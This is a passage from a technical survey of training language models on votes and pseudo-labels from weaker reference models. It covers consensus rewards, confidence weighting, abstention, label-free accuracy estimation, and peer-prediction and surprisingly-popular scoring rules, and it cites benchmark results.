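| 1.5B | Own most frequent answer | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Consensus of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | True label | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B | Own most frequent answer | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B | Consensus of other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B | True label | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, the 1.5B policy gained three times as much from the consensus as from its own votes, and most of what it gained from true labels. The 7B policy did about equally well with the consensus or its own votes. Liu writes that the consensus matched or beat the 7B policy's own votes on every benchmark, but those votes did slightly better on MATH-500 and GPQA.

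Each row comes from a single training run, and Liu treats differences of less than a point as noise. The real noise may be larger, because the 7B policy gained 4 points more on GSM8K from the consensus than from true labels. The three other models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, were all larger than the 1.5B policy, and Liu does not show that they were weaker than the 7B policy, so the runs do not directly test the cap.

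A third policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is more relevant to the cap. It had already gone through instruction training and scored 76% on MATH-500 before these experiments. Training on any of the three targets, including the true labels, did not change its accuracy. The consensus therefore helped only policies that could still improve with this kind of training.

### Elicitation or new ability

A policy trained on the votes of weaker models can surpass them in two ways. The training may teach it to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only elicit an ability it already had. Both raise its score, but elicitation can raise it only as far as the policy's existing ability allows.

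Qwen2.5-7B's score before training is uncertain, which makes elicitation plausible. On MATH-500, Liu measured 50.5%, Yang and colleagues measured 58.6%, and Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, measured 63.0%. The weights were the same, so the prompts, sampling and grading must explain the 12.5-point difference. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may not finish a solution or state the result in the expected form.

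An agreement reward can correct such habits even if many pseudo-labels are wrong. To match any consensus, right or wrong, the policy must finish within the length limit and give an answer the program can read, so every question pushes it to do both. Wrong pseudo-labels push it toward a different wrong answer on each question, so their effects may not add up in the same way. If this is what happens, the third premise is false, because the policy learns something that the individual pseudo-labels do not contain.

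*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* shows that models can make such gains after training on just eight problems with true labels. The table gives their gains on MATH-500 by the time the training reward stopped rising.

| Model | Gain from eight mathematics problems | Gain from eight science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1 points | 32.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.7 points | 25.3 points |
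| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8 points | 7.3 points |

Qwen2.5-1.5B improved as much in mathematics after training on eight science problems as after training on eight mathematics problems. In another run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points on MATH-500 after training on eight problems about graphs and grids. So few problems can hardly have taught these models much mathematics, so most of the gain probably came from eliciting ability they already had.

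Random rewards are a more extreme case. The same study cites *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as true labels, and for the warning that methods which succeed with one model family often fail with another. A random reward is as likely to go to a wrong answer as to a right one, so the simplified model of GRPO predicts no systematic change in accuracy. The gains must come from something it leaves out, such as clipping or the weights that all questions share. Qwen2.5-7B is therefore a risky choice for showing that a particular reward is informative.

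The best control for Co-RL would also be a random reward, which Yang and colleagues did not test. For each group of 12 answers, a program would count how many match the reference's vote, then reward that many answers at random. Updates would be as frequent as before, but the rewards would contain no information about which answer the reference preferred. If Qwen2.5-7B still rose to about 55%, the 3B model's votes would explain very little of its improvement to 55.8%. If it stayed near 50%, the votes would explain most of that improvement.

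This control would not show whether a policy can learn a new ability from weaker references, since true votes may just be better at eliciting an old one. Testing that requires a policy that has already trained on true labels until it stopped improving. If it then improved with weaker references, it would probably have learned something new from them, and if it lost accuracy, that would be the decline the cap argument predicts. Liu's run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes closest to this test. The policy neither improved nor declined, but Liu's training method, unlike GRPO, does not penalize correct minority answers.

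Counting how many problems the policy can solve at least once in many attempts would also help. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, this number should barely rise. Liu cites Yue and colleagues (2025) for the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out solutions that repeated sampling from the original model can already find. Yue and colleagues studied verifiable rewards, which suggests that training on true labels has much the same limitation.

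How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on what it learned beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that Llama models quickly reached the maximum training reward but improved little on new problems. They often answered the training problems correctly with reasoning that did not support the answer, which suggests memorization. A lack of variety in their answers did not explain the failure, because their answers stayed more varied than those of the Qwen models.

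The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on worked solutions with explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning. After this, reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on new problems when it used few examples, wrong labels, or rewards based on the model's own outputs. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. Further pretraining on mathematical text strengthened the effect. A trainer who plans to use weak references may get more from preparing the model before reinforcement learning than from adding another reference.

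### Wrong labels that training can tolerate

Weak references give some wrong pseudo-labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested the effect of wrong labels by corrupting those of up to 90% of the training problems. Qwen models could still improve in mathematics and science with noisy labels. Once half or more of the labels were wrong, results on new problems got worse for Llama in mathematics and for Qwen on graph problems. Llama's training reward rose about equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so the model was apparently learning the wrong answers too.

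Artificially corrupted labels may be less harmful than a weaker model's errors. A corrupted label has no effect if the policy never gives that answer, whereas a weaker model is more likely to make a plausible mistake that the policy also makes occasionally. Training that works with 50% corrupted labels may therefore fail with a reference that is wrong 50% of the time.

Liang and colleagues reduced the number of harmful labels with a filter based on the answers of the student, the model being trained. Their method, SwS, finds problems that the student repeatedly fails during reinforcement learning and has a larger model write new problems on the same concepts. Another model, the teacher, then answers the new problems to provide labels. In one experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which they describe as generally weaker than the student, a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already been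 trained with true labels.

The method selected the new problems in two steps.

1. The teacher answered each problem several times. A problem stayed only if at least half of its answers agreed, and this shared answer became the pseudo-label.
2. The student then answered the problem several times. The problem stayed only if the share of answers that matched the pseudo-label was neither too low nor too high, for example between 25% and 75%.

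Liang and colleagues introduced the second step to remove problems that were too easy or too hard, but it also removes many wrong labels. When the teacher is wrong, the student rarely gives the same wrong answer, so few of its answers match the teacher's and the step discards the problem. The discarded problems include those that the student confidently gets right and the teacher gets wrong, where an agreement reward would be most misleading.

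The student improved on everything that Liang and colleagues list for this experiment. Selected results:

| Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 7.2% | 17.5% |
| MATH geometry | 66.8% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| MATH precalculus | 63.2% | 71.2% | 74.6% |
| MATH counting and probability | 71.2% | 81.4% | 80.4% |

The teacher scored higher than the student on GSM8K and on six of the seven MATH categories, so only the AIME 2024 and geometry tests have a weaker teacher and a stronger student. The gain in geometry was only 0.7 points.

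The 3.7-point gain on AIME 2024 is also hard to credit to the teacher alone, because the student kept training on its original problems with true labels. In a separate run by Liang and colleagues, continued training on those problems alone led to a score of 14.5%. The teacher's labels may therefore have added about 3 points, or about one more solved problem out of 30. With a stronger model as the teacher, the student scored 18.3%, so using the weaker teacher lowered the score only slightly on this benchmark.

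The filter cannot remove every harmful label. Suppose the student answers a problem eight times, with six right answers and two that match the teacher's wrong one. The match rate is 25%, just enough to pass the filter, so GRPO reinforces the two wrong answers. With only one match, the rate would be 12.5% and the filter would remove the problem. But it would also remove a problem on which the teacher is right and the student finds the right answer only once in eight attempts.

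## Weighting the references by confidence and letting them abstain

Liang and colleagues' filter withholds the reward on some questions, so the cap argument's fifth premise, that every question carries the full reward, does not hold. A trainer can also give some votes more weight than others, or shrink the updates on questions where the references are unsure. Each approach requires an estimate of when the references are right, which without labels has to come from how often the models agree.

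### How much each vote should count

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the best weights for independent voters in 1982. With two options, the derivation is short.

1. Before anyone votes, both options are equally likely to be right. Voter i is right with probability a_i.
2. A vote for option A is a_i/(1 − a_i) times as likely if A is right as if B is right. A vote for B shifts the odds by the same factor the other way.
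3. Because the voters are independent, these factors multiply.
4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The more probable option is therefore the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where each voter's weight is ln(a_i/(1 − a_i)).

A voter that is right half the time gets a weight of 0. A reference that is right 65% of the time gets 0.62, and a policy that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. If two references agree on an answer that differs from the policy's, their total weight is 1.24, so the policy's answer should stand. If three do, their total is 1.86, so their answer, which is right in 62% of such cases, should replace the policy's.

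With two references, the weighted vote always follows the policy and is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.7% when all three votes count equally. With three references, it is right 82.1% of the time, but the references overrule the policy on only 9% of questions, so a reward based on this vote mostly rewards the policy's usual answer. The trainer would need to take the policy's vote from a fixed copy to limit the risks of self-voting.

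Two references can together outweigh the policy when there are more options. With ten options and evenly spread wrong answers, the weight becomes ln(9a/(1 − a)), which is 3.58 for the policy and 2.82 for each reference. Independent models rarely choose the same one of nine wrong options, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right.

Correlated errors reduce the weight that the references' agreement should carry. With two options and an error correlation of 0.47, Liu's formula implies that three references that agree have a combined weight of 0.97, about half of what they would have if their errors were independent. Eleven would have to agree to outweigh the policy, even if the policy's errors were independent of theirs.

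Liu tested a simpler weighting on real models. Three models voted on candidate solutions, and each vote counted in proportion to the model's measured accuracy. Compared with equal votes, this changed the results by at most 1.1 points, and on GPQA it lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 34.8%. Liu concludes that an unweighted majority is the right rule.

That conclusion may not hold for very unequal models. If three voters are each right more than half the time, accuracy weights cannot overturn a two-to-one majority, because two weights above 0.5 sum to more than 1. The weights then matter only when all three voters disagree. A policy with 80% accuracy would be outvoted by two references with 65% accuracy each (0.80 against 1.30), although log-odds weights would let it win. Another of Liu's results suggests that equal votes can give weaker members too much influence. Dropping either Qwen or DeepSeek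 from the panel of four raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70% to 77%, a difference of only two problems.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Log-odds weights require each model's accuracy, which a trainer without labels cannot measure directly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces the usual solution back at least to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated raters' error rates without knowing the correct answers. The solution relies on accurate raters agreeing with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

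In the simplest case, three models answer two-option questions independently, and each is equally accurate whichever option is right. If c₁₂ is the share of questions on which models 1 and 2 agree, then

2c₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. The solution for the first model is

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1)/(2c₂₃ − 1)

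Three good models and three equally bad ones would both satisfy the equations, so the trainer also has to assume that the models do better than chance.

Errors that the references share can reverse the result. In the table, the policy is right 80% of the time and two references are each right 65% of the time. The policy's errors are independent of the references' errors in both columns.

| | References' errors independent | References' errors correlated at 0.47 |
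|---|---|---|
| Policy agrees with each reference | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| References agree with each other | 54.5% | 75.9% |
| Estimated accuracy of the policy | 80% | 63% |
| Estimated accuracy of each reference | 65% | 86% |

The method treats the references' extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. In the second column, it gives each reference a weight of 1.81 and the policy 0.51. The weighted vote then always matches an equal vote, which is right 72% of the time, while the policy alone is right 80% of the time. Real policies also share errors with their references, which would reduce the distortion, but a strong policy with two references from one other model family could come close to this case.

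*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* points out that, without independence, Dawid and Skene's approach no longer gives a single answer, and agreement data can only narrow the accuracies to a range. *CARE* (2026) bounds the error in the estimated weights when a method ignores influences that judges share. The bound grows as those influences get stronger and shrinks as the true quality of the responses affects the scores more.

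### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies label-free estimation to language models with a method called Weaver. The paper used Weaver to choose among 100 responses to each question, based on scores from 33 verifiers. These verifiers were reward models and language models prompted to score responses. The method has four steps.

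1. It converts every verifier's scores into yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response is correct.
2. It discards verifiers that say yes or no too often to be informative.
3. It estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts right responses and how often it accepts wrong ones, by finding the rates that best reproduce the observed agreement between pairs of verifiers.
4. It combines the verdicts into a probability that each response is correct, again assuming that verifiers err independently, and chooses the most probable response.

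Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts a response, it adds ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 to the log-odds that the response is right. If it rejects the response, it adds ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. This is the same rule as for voters, with separate weights for acceptance and rejection.

Weaver still uses correct answers for 1% of the questions, about five to ten of them, to set the thresholds and estimate how often responses are right. That would be far too few to learn the weights directly. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted weighted combinations to 1% of the labels instead of all of them, accuracy fell by about 20% on average.

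| Method of choosing a response | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Majority vote over 100 responses | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

The responses came from Llama 3.3 70B, and some verifiers were as large as the model they judged. In a smaller experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0%, against 57.2% for the majority vote. Small verifiers can therefore contain a lot of useful information. However, reward models have also learned from human preferences, and a reference that only answers questions may not have.

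Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding verifiers, which they attribute partly to biases the verifiers share on hard examples. They also tried fitting a separate model to each level of difficulty, which should make the verifiers' errors within each level more independent. However, they measured difficulty by the proportion of correct responses, which requires labels.

A verifier that chooses good responses may still give a poor training signal. In the Stanford course report *Beyond Strict Verification*, Saad-Falcon and Juravsky trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the judgments of a small verifier that had learned to imitate Weaver. They sampled 256 solutions to each of 372 MATH-500 problems, paired high-scoring solutions with low-scoring ones, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair (Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO). Neither of their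 two runs beat the starting model on the remaining 128 problems.

The pairs explain part of this failure. When one solution came from the upper half of the scores and the other from the lower half, the preferred solution was right and the other wrong in only 14% of pairs. In 8% it was the other way round, and in 78% both were right or both were wrong. The policy was a small model, not one stronger than its verifiers, so the experiment does not test the cap. But it suggests that weights that work well for choosing the best of 100 responses can still give noisy comparisons between two of them.

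### Abstention in the example with 100 questions

Abstention sets the weight of some questions to zero. In the earlier example, the policy was right on 80 questions and the consensus on 65, and complete imitation brought the policy down to 65. Now the trainer rewards the policy only on the 60 questions where the references agree most strongly.

| | Both right | Only the policy right | Only the consensus right | Both wrong | Total |
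|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 52 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| Not rewarded | 6 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 40 |

If the policy imitates the consensus completely on the rewarded questions, it gets 56 of them right. If its answers to the other 40 don't change, it still gets 25 of those right, for a total of 81. Abstention removes from the reward 19 of the 22 questions on which a correct minority answer would have been penalized.

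The consensus is still the weaker model overall, but it is right on 56 of the 60 rewarded questions and the policy on 55, so the policy gains only one correct answer by matching it. Even a perfect consensus on these 60 questions could raise the policy only to 85, because 15 of its 20 mistakes are on questions that carry no reward. Abstention therefore removes most of the harm but gives the policy little to learn from, especially on hard questions. The policy's answers to those questions can still change, for better or worse, because the model uses the same weights for every question.

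### How often a unanimous panel is right

Liu measured how accurate a panel of four models was when all its members agreed. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Benchmark | Share of questions with a unanimous panel | Accuracy when unanimous | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 92.5% | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 100% | 55% |
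| GPQA | 13% | 76.9% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70.2% | 23% |

On MATH-500, a trainer could reward answers to 85% of the questions with almost no wrong pseudo-labels. Accepting three votes out of four would raise coverage to 94% and lower pseudo-label accuracy only to 98.5%. On GPQA, the same change raises coverage from 13% to 31% and lowers accuracy to 69.4%.

Some of these figures are uncertain because the benchmarks are small. The perfect score on AIME 2024 comes from only ten problems. On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on 26 questions and was marked wrong on six of them, but two of those were the grading errors that Liu found, so the real accuracy was about 85%. The other four errors are part of the shared-error floor, which no agreement threshold can remove.

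The panel must be more accurate than the policy on the unanimous questions, so high accuracy on them is also not enough. These questions tend to be easier, so a policy that is right 80% of the time overall will probably be right more often on them.

Liu's panel consisted of strong models. For four references with 65% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.47, his formula predicts that the panel will be unanimous on 43% of questions with open answers, where half of the wrong answers coincide, and that 98% of the unanimous answers will be right. With two options, it predicts unanimity on 56% of questions, but only 74% of the unanimous answers will be right, which is below the policy's overall accuracy. Abstention is therefore much more promising for open mathematics problems than for true-or-false questions.

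### Whether weak models know when they are wrong

With a single reference, the usual measure of confidence is the share of its samples that give the most frequent answer. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) checked this measure in *RESTRAIN* by drawing 64 samples per problem from two models on the DAPO collection. The most frequent answer was right more often when its share was larger, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the share was small, so low agreement is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

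High agreement is harder to interpret, because the vote share measures only how consistent the reference is. It predicts correctness only because models are consistently right more often than consistently wrong. That may not hold on hard or misleading questions, and a trainer needs labels to find out where it fails.

The evidence from panels is mixed too. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) reports 91% accuracy on GPQA when at least 20 verifiers agreed and 48% when they were evenly split. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A bias toward one label can make a whole panel confidently wrong. About half of these shared mistakes came from wrongly choosing "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items.

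A single model's agreement with itself can signal errors better than agreement between models. On AIME 2024, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model. The mixed panels were more accurate, but the chance that a right decision had more agreement than a wrong one was 10 to 13 percentage points lower for them. A trainer could use both signals by taking the answer from several references and rewarding it only if each reference also gives it consistently.

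A trainer could also predict when the *policy* is right. *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* reports that smaller models can predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model will answer a question correctly. The trainer could then withhold the agreement reward where the policy is probably right and the references disagree with it, since that is where the reward does the most harm. Fitting such a predictor would presumably need some questions with known answers.

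Filtering by consistency has already worked in supervised fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues' strong student did better when trained on only the weak model's consistent answers than when trained on all of them.

### Confidence weights in reinforcement learning

A trainer can multiply each question's update by a confidence weight instead of choosing between full reward and none. With GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantages or the loss. If it multiplies the 0-or-1 rewards, dividing by the rewards' standard deviation cancels it, and a question with a weight of 0.1 gets the same update as one with a weight of 1.

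In the simplified model of a single question, a positive weight changes how fast the policy learns but not which answer it learns. If the consensus is usually wrong, the policy still learns the wrong answer with a weight of 0.1, but takes ten times as long as with a weight of 1. Only a weight of zero prevents this. Smaller weights can still help in practice, because training is short and updates on other questions may push the policy away from the wrong answer.

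*AQA-TTRL* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about audio, multiplies each advantage by e raised to the power of the vote share. An answer with 25% of the votes gets a weight of 1.28 and a unanimous one gets 2.72. The narrow range limits the damage from confident errors, but it also gives a very uncertain pseudo-label almost half the weight of a unanimous one.

Other methods change which answer becomes the pseudo-label, or how much the trainer relies on it:

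- *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) weights each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, so a correct minority answer can win if the model was more confident while deriving it.
- *PaceReasoner* (2026) takes its main pseudo-label from the model's long solutions, and relies more on a vote over all solutions when the long ones disagree. It warns that a confidently wrong consensus can still reinforce errors.
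- The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses the reliability of each question's vote to reduce the influence of pseudo-labels that might have changed with a different set of samples. This helps with chance errors but not with consistent ones.

Confidence seems to be more dangerous as the reward itself than as a weight on the references. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* rewarded models for being confident in each next token. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed when trained on science questions. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, collapsed after about 200 steps on MATH, though it stayed stable with a majority-vote reward.

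The most detailed comparison of weights and thresholds comes from Yu and colleagues, whose method, RESTRAIN, changes GRPO in three ways.

1. It treats every answer in the group as a possible pseudo-label, and gives more weight to those with more votes.
2. If even the most frequent answer has too few votes, it sets all rewards to zero and subtracts a fixed amount from every advantage, on the assumption that all the answers are wrong.
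3. It multiplies each question's update by a weight that depends on how consistently the model answered that question before training. This weight stays fixed, so the model cannot raise it by becoming overconfident.

The first change works like gradual abstention if a group contains only two different answers. Switching which answer counts as correct flips the sign of every advantage, so the two updates offset each other. With weights proportional to the votes, a five-to-three split leaves 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 of the usual push toward the majority answer, and a four-to-four split leaves none.

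Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems from the DAPO collection, using only its own votes. They compared RESTRAIN with plain majority voting and with a version that keeps only problems with a large majority, the simplest form of abstention.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 7.9% | 38.0% |
| Majority vote on all problems | 76.3% | 8.3% | 42.2% |
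| Majority vote on confident problems only | 77.8% | 7.9% | 42.8% |
| RESTRAIN | 83.0% | 17.9% | 51.0% |
| True labels | 85.0% | 20.8% | 51.4% |

Simple abstention improved the average by only 0.6 points over ordinary voting. On AIME 2025, the hardest of these benchmarks, the model scored the same as before training, as one would expect if hard problems rarely produce a reward. RESTRAIN did much better, and its average nearly matched the one for true labels. It came that close because it beat true labels on two science benchmarks. On the four mathematics benchmarks it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for true labels. The gap in the overall average was also larger with OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a model built on Llama, where RESTRAIN averaged 35.8% and true labels 39.6%.

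These results show that using uncertain votes better can recover much of what plain voting loses. They do not show how well this works with weaker references, because the policy supplied its own votes. The second change would be especially risky with separate references. In the example with 100 questions, the policy is right on 25 of the 40 questions where the references are unsure, and penalizing every answer to those 40 would also penalize the 25 correct ones.

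### Weighting models by their measured ability

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weights whole models by ability. In its method, HACPO, several models answer the same questions and train on each other's solutions as well as their own. Each model's capability is its average reward on the current batch. When one model trains on another's solution, HACPO multiplies the solution's advantage by the other model's capability divided by that of the model being trained. If a policy is right 80% of the time and another model 65%, the weaker model's solutions get a weight of 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 when the policy trains on them, and the policy's solutions get a weight of 1.23 when the weaker model trains on them.

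In one experiment, Qwen3-4B trained together with the more accurate Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model trained alone used GSPO, a variant of GRPO, with twice as many of its own solutions.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 78.9% |
| Alone | 69.1% | 79.9% |
| Shared solutions, no adjustments | 58.3% | 69.1% |
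| HACPO | 75.5% | 81.8% |

The stronger model gained from a partner that was 15 points less accurate, but only with HACPO's adjustments. Without them, sharing solutions made both models worse than before training. The capability weights alone may not explain the difference, because HACPO also reduces the influence of solutions that the model being trained is unlikely to write and limits how much they can change it.

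HACPO needs true labels to reward solutions and to measure capability. These labels ensure that a weaker partner's wrong solutions get a low reward, while its correct solutions may show the stronger model a new approach. This result is therefore not evidence that the stronger model can learn from the partner's votes.

Replacing the true labels with a consensus would also distort the weights, because a model's capability would then be measured by how often it agrees with the consensus. In the example with 100 questions, the policy and the consensus are both right on 58 and both wrong on 13. The policy would therefore score between 58% and 71%, depending on how often their wrong answers match, although its real accuracy is 80%. References that usually vote with the majority could score higher than the policy and so receive more weight.

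A small labeled set can correct this. With 400 labeled questions, the standard error of an 80% accuracy estimate is 2 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a policy from references that are 15 points weaker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using such trusted examples to estimate accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new data. The right method depends on whether errors are shared by most of the panel or concentrated in a small group of its members.

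The trusted answers must not come from the same kind of models as the panel. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that if the people or models who built a trusted set share the judges' biases, corrections based on it go wrong without warning. It proposes a way to measure this shared bias, but every real panel in its tests failed the check the method requires. For a trainer with weak references, a few hundred independently verified answers are therefore more useful than a larger set labeled by another language model.

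## Rewarding informative answers instead of matching ones

The cap argument's first premise, that the consensus answer gets the highest reward, is true of an agreement reward by definition. But a trainer can compute other rewards from weaker models' answers. Two ideas from research on surveys and crowdsourcing, the surprisingly popular rule and peer prediction, can favor a correct minority answer without anyone checking which answer is correct.

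### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each voter for an answer and a forecast of how the others will answer, then select the answer that is more common than the voters forecast.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in one of their studies said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence did not change the result. But people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. Both groups therefore forecast a larger share of yes votes than there actually was, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

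Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes when it is not. Everyone knows both percentages, starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, and treats their own impression as evidence.

1. A yes voter believes that yes is right with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so forecasts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% yes votes.
2. A no voter believes that yes is right with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and so forecasts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% yes votes.
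3. Since 60% of people vote yes, the average forecast is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73% yes votes.
4. The actual share of yes votes is 60%, below the forecast. The share of no votes is 40%, above the forecast of 27%, so the rule selects "no".

Every forecast lies between 60% and 90% because the voters are unsure which case is real. The right answer always gets more votes than it would if it were wrong, so its actual share exceeds the forecasts.

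For questions with two options, Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule selects the right answer under these assumptions:

- There are unlimited voters, who reason perfectly about probabilities.
- They know how the votes would split if either answer were right.
- Their evidence is independent once the right answer is given.
- Not everyone votes for the right answer.

With more options, the people who vote for an answer must also consider it more probable than other voters do. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For example, voters who find forecasting too hard and guess an even split only move the result closer to an ordinary majority vote.

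The rule also worked with real people, making 21% fewer errors than majority voting on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split. The artworks show a typical failure of majority voting. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned toward a low price, and the vote counted this shared assumption once per person. An average professional correctly judged a $100,000 work to be worth more than $30,000 about 30% of the time, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to accept the higher price.

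### Language models as the voters

A trainer could also ask the references for forecasts, or estimate the forecasts from the references' past answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues tried estimating them in *Beyond Majority Voting* (not the paper of the same name about confidence in reasoning steps). They calculated how often one model chooses an option when another does. With these forecasts, the surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority voting. In a simulation of two-option questions with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, it scored 79.9% and majority voting scored 85.1%.

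In one of their examples, two models are always right and two always guess. If both guessers choose the wrong option, the vote is tied. The two reliable models always agree with each other, so their agreement is unsurprising, and the rule selects the guessers' answer.

Ai and colleagues attribute the result to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule little to correct. The forecasts are also averages over all questions, so they don't show when a particular question is misleading. People who know about Harrisburg can predict the common mistake on that question. References would need to predict such mistakes too for the rule to work as intended.

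An inverse version of the rule did better, scoring 90.5% in the simulation. It uses the forecast each model would have made if it had given a different answer. But neither this version nor the paper's other methods corrected many shared errors. On 13,886 multiple-choice questions where at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7%, and the best method without labels 24.8%.

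*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the idea to responses from a single model. With GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, this improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points, but did not help in every case. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so it particularly suits a rule that discounts popular answers.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

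Crowdsourcing researchers call the agreement reward "output agreement". According to *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), it gives people a reason to be honest if their beliefs are "self-dominating", meaning they think their own answer is the one a peer is most likely to give. The no voters in the Philadelphia example do not meet this condition. They expect 66% of the others to say yes, so they would earn more by saying yes too. A strong policy that recognizes a common mistake has the same incentive to repeat it.

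Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead scores a report by how much it helps to predict a peer's report. One common version is

score = ln P(peer's answer | your answer) − ln P(peer's answer)

In the Philadelphia example, someone who has seen no answers would give a 75% chance that a randomly chosen peer says yes. This rises to 78% after one person says yes and falls to 66% after one person says no. If the peer says no, a report of "no" earns ln(0.34/0.25) = 0.31 and a report of "yes" earns ln(0.22/0.25) = −0.13. Averaged over peers, the scores are:

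| | Average score for "yes" | Average score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is not the capital (60% say yes) | −0.028 | +0.046 |
| Philadelphia is the capital (90% say yes) | +0.023 | −0.084 |

Most people say "yes" in both cases, so an agreement reward would favor that answer. Rewarding informative answers gives the right answer the higher score each time, so the first premise is false for this reward.

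Voters whose honest answer is no also have a reason to give it, even though they cannot be sure which case is real. Their expected reward is +0.020 for saying no and −0.018 for saying yes.

The calculation requires knowing how people's answers are related, but not which answer is right. Lu, Xu and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that this requirement was long the main obstacle to using peer prediction. Later methods estimated the relationship from many similar tasks or asked people for forecasts, but neither approach works well for free text. Lu and colleagues therefore used a language model, which can estimate how probable one text is given another.

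### Peer prediction between language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The method scores one participant's answer (the source) against another's (the target), using probabilities calculated by a separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert.

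1. The expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how the two are related.
2. It then sees the new question and the source's answer, and a program records the log-probability it gives to the target's actual answer.
3. The program does the same without showing the expert any of the source's answers.
4. The first log-probability minus the second is the source's score, which is then averaged over all targets and experts.

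The scores cover the full response, including the reasoning. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question form a pair for training with Direct Preference Optimization. Gorbett and Shirazi's likelihood reward favors responses to which the weaker model assigns high probability. Here, a response to which the expert assigns low probability can still score well if it helps the expert predict what another participant wrote.

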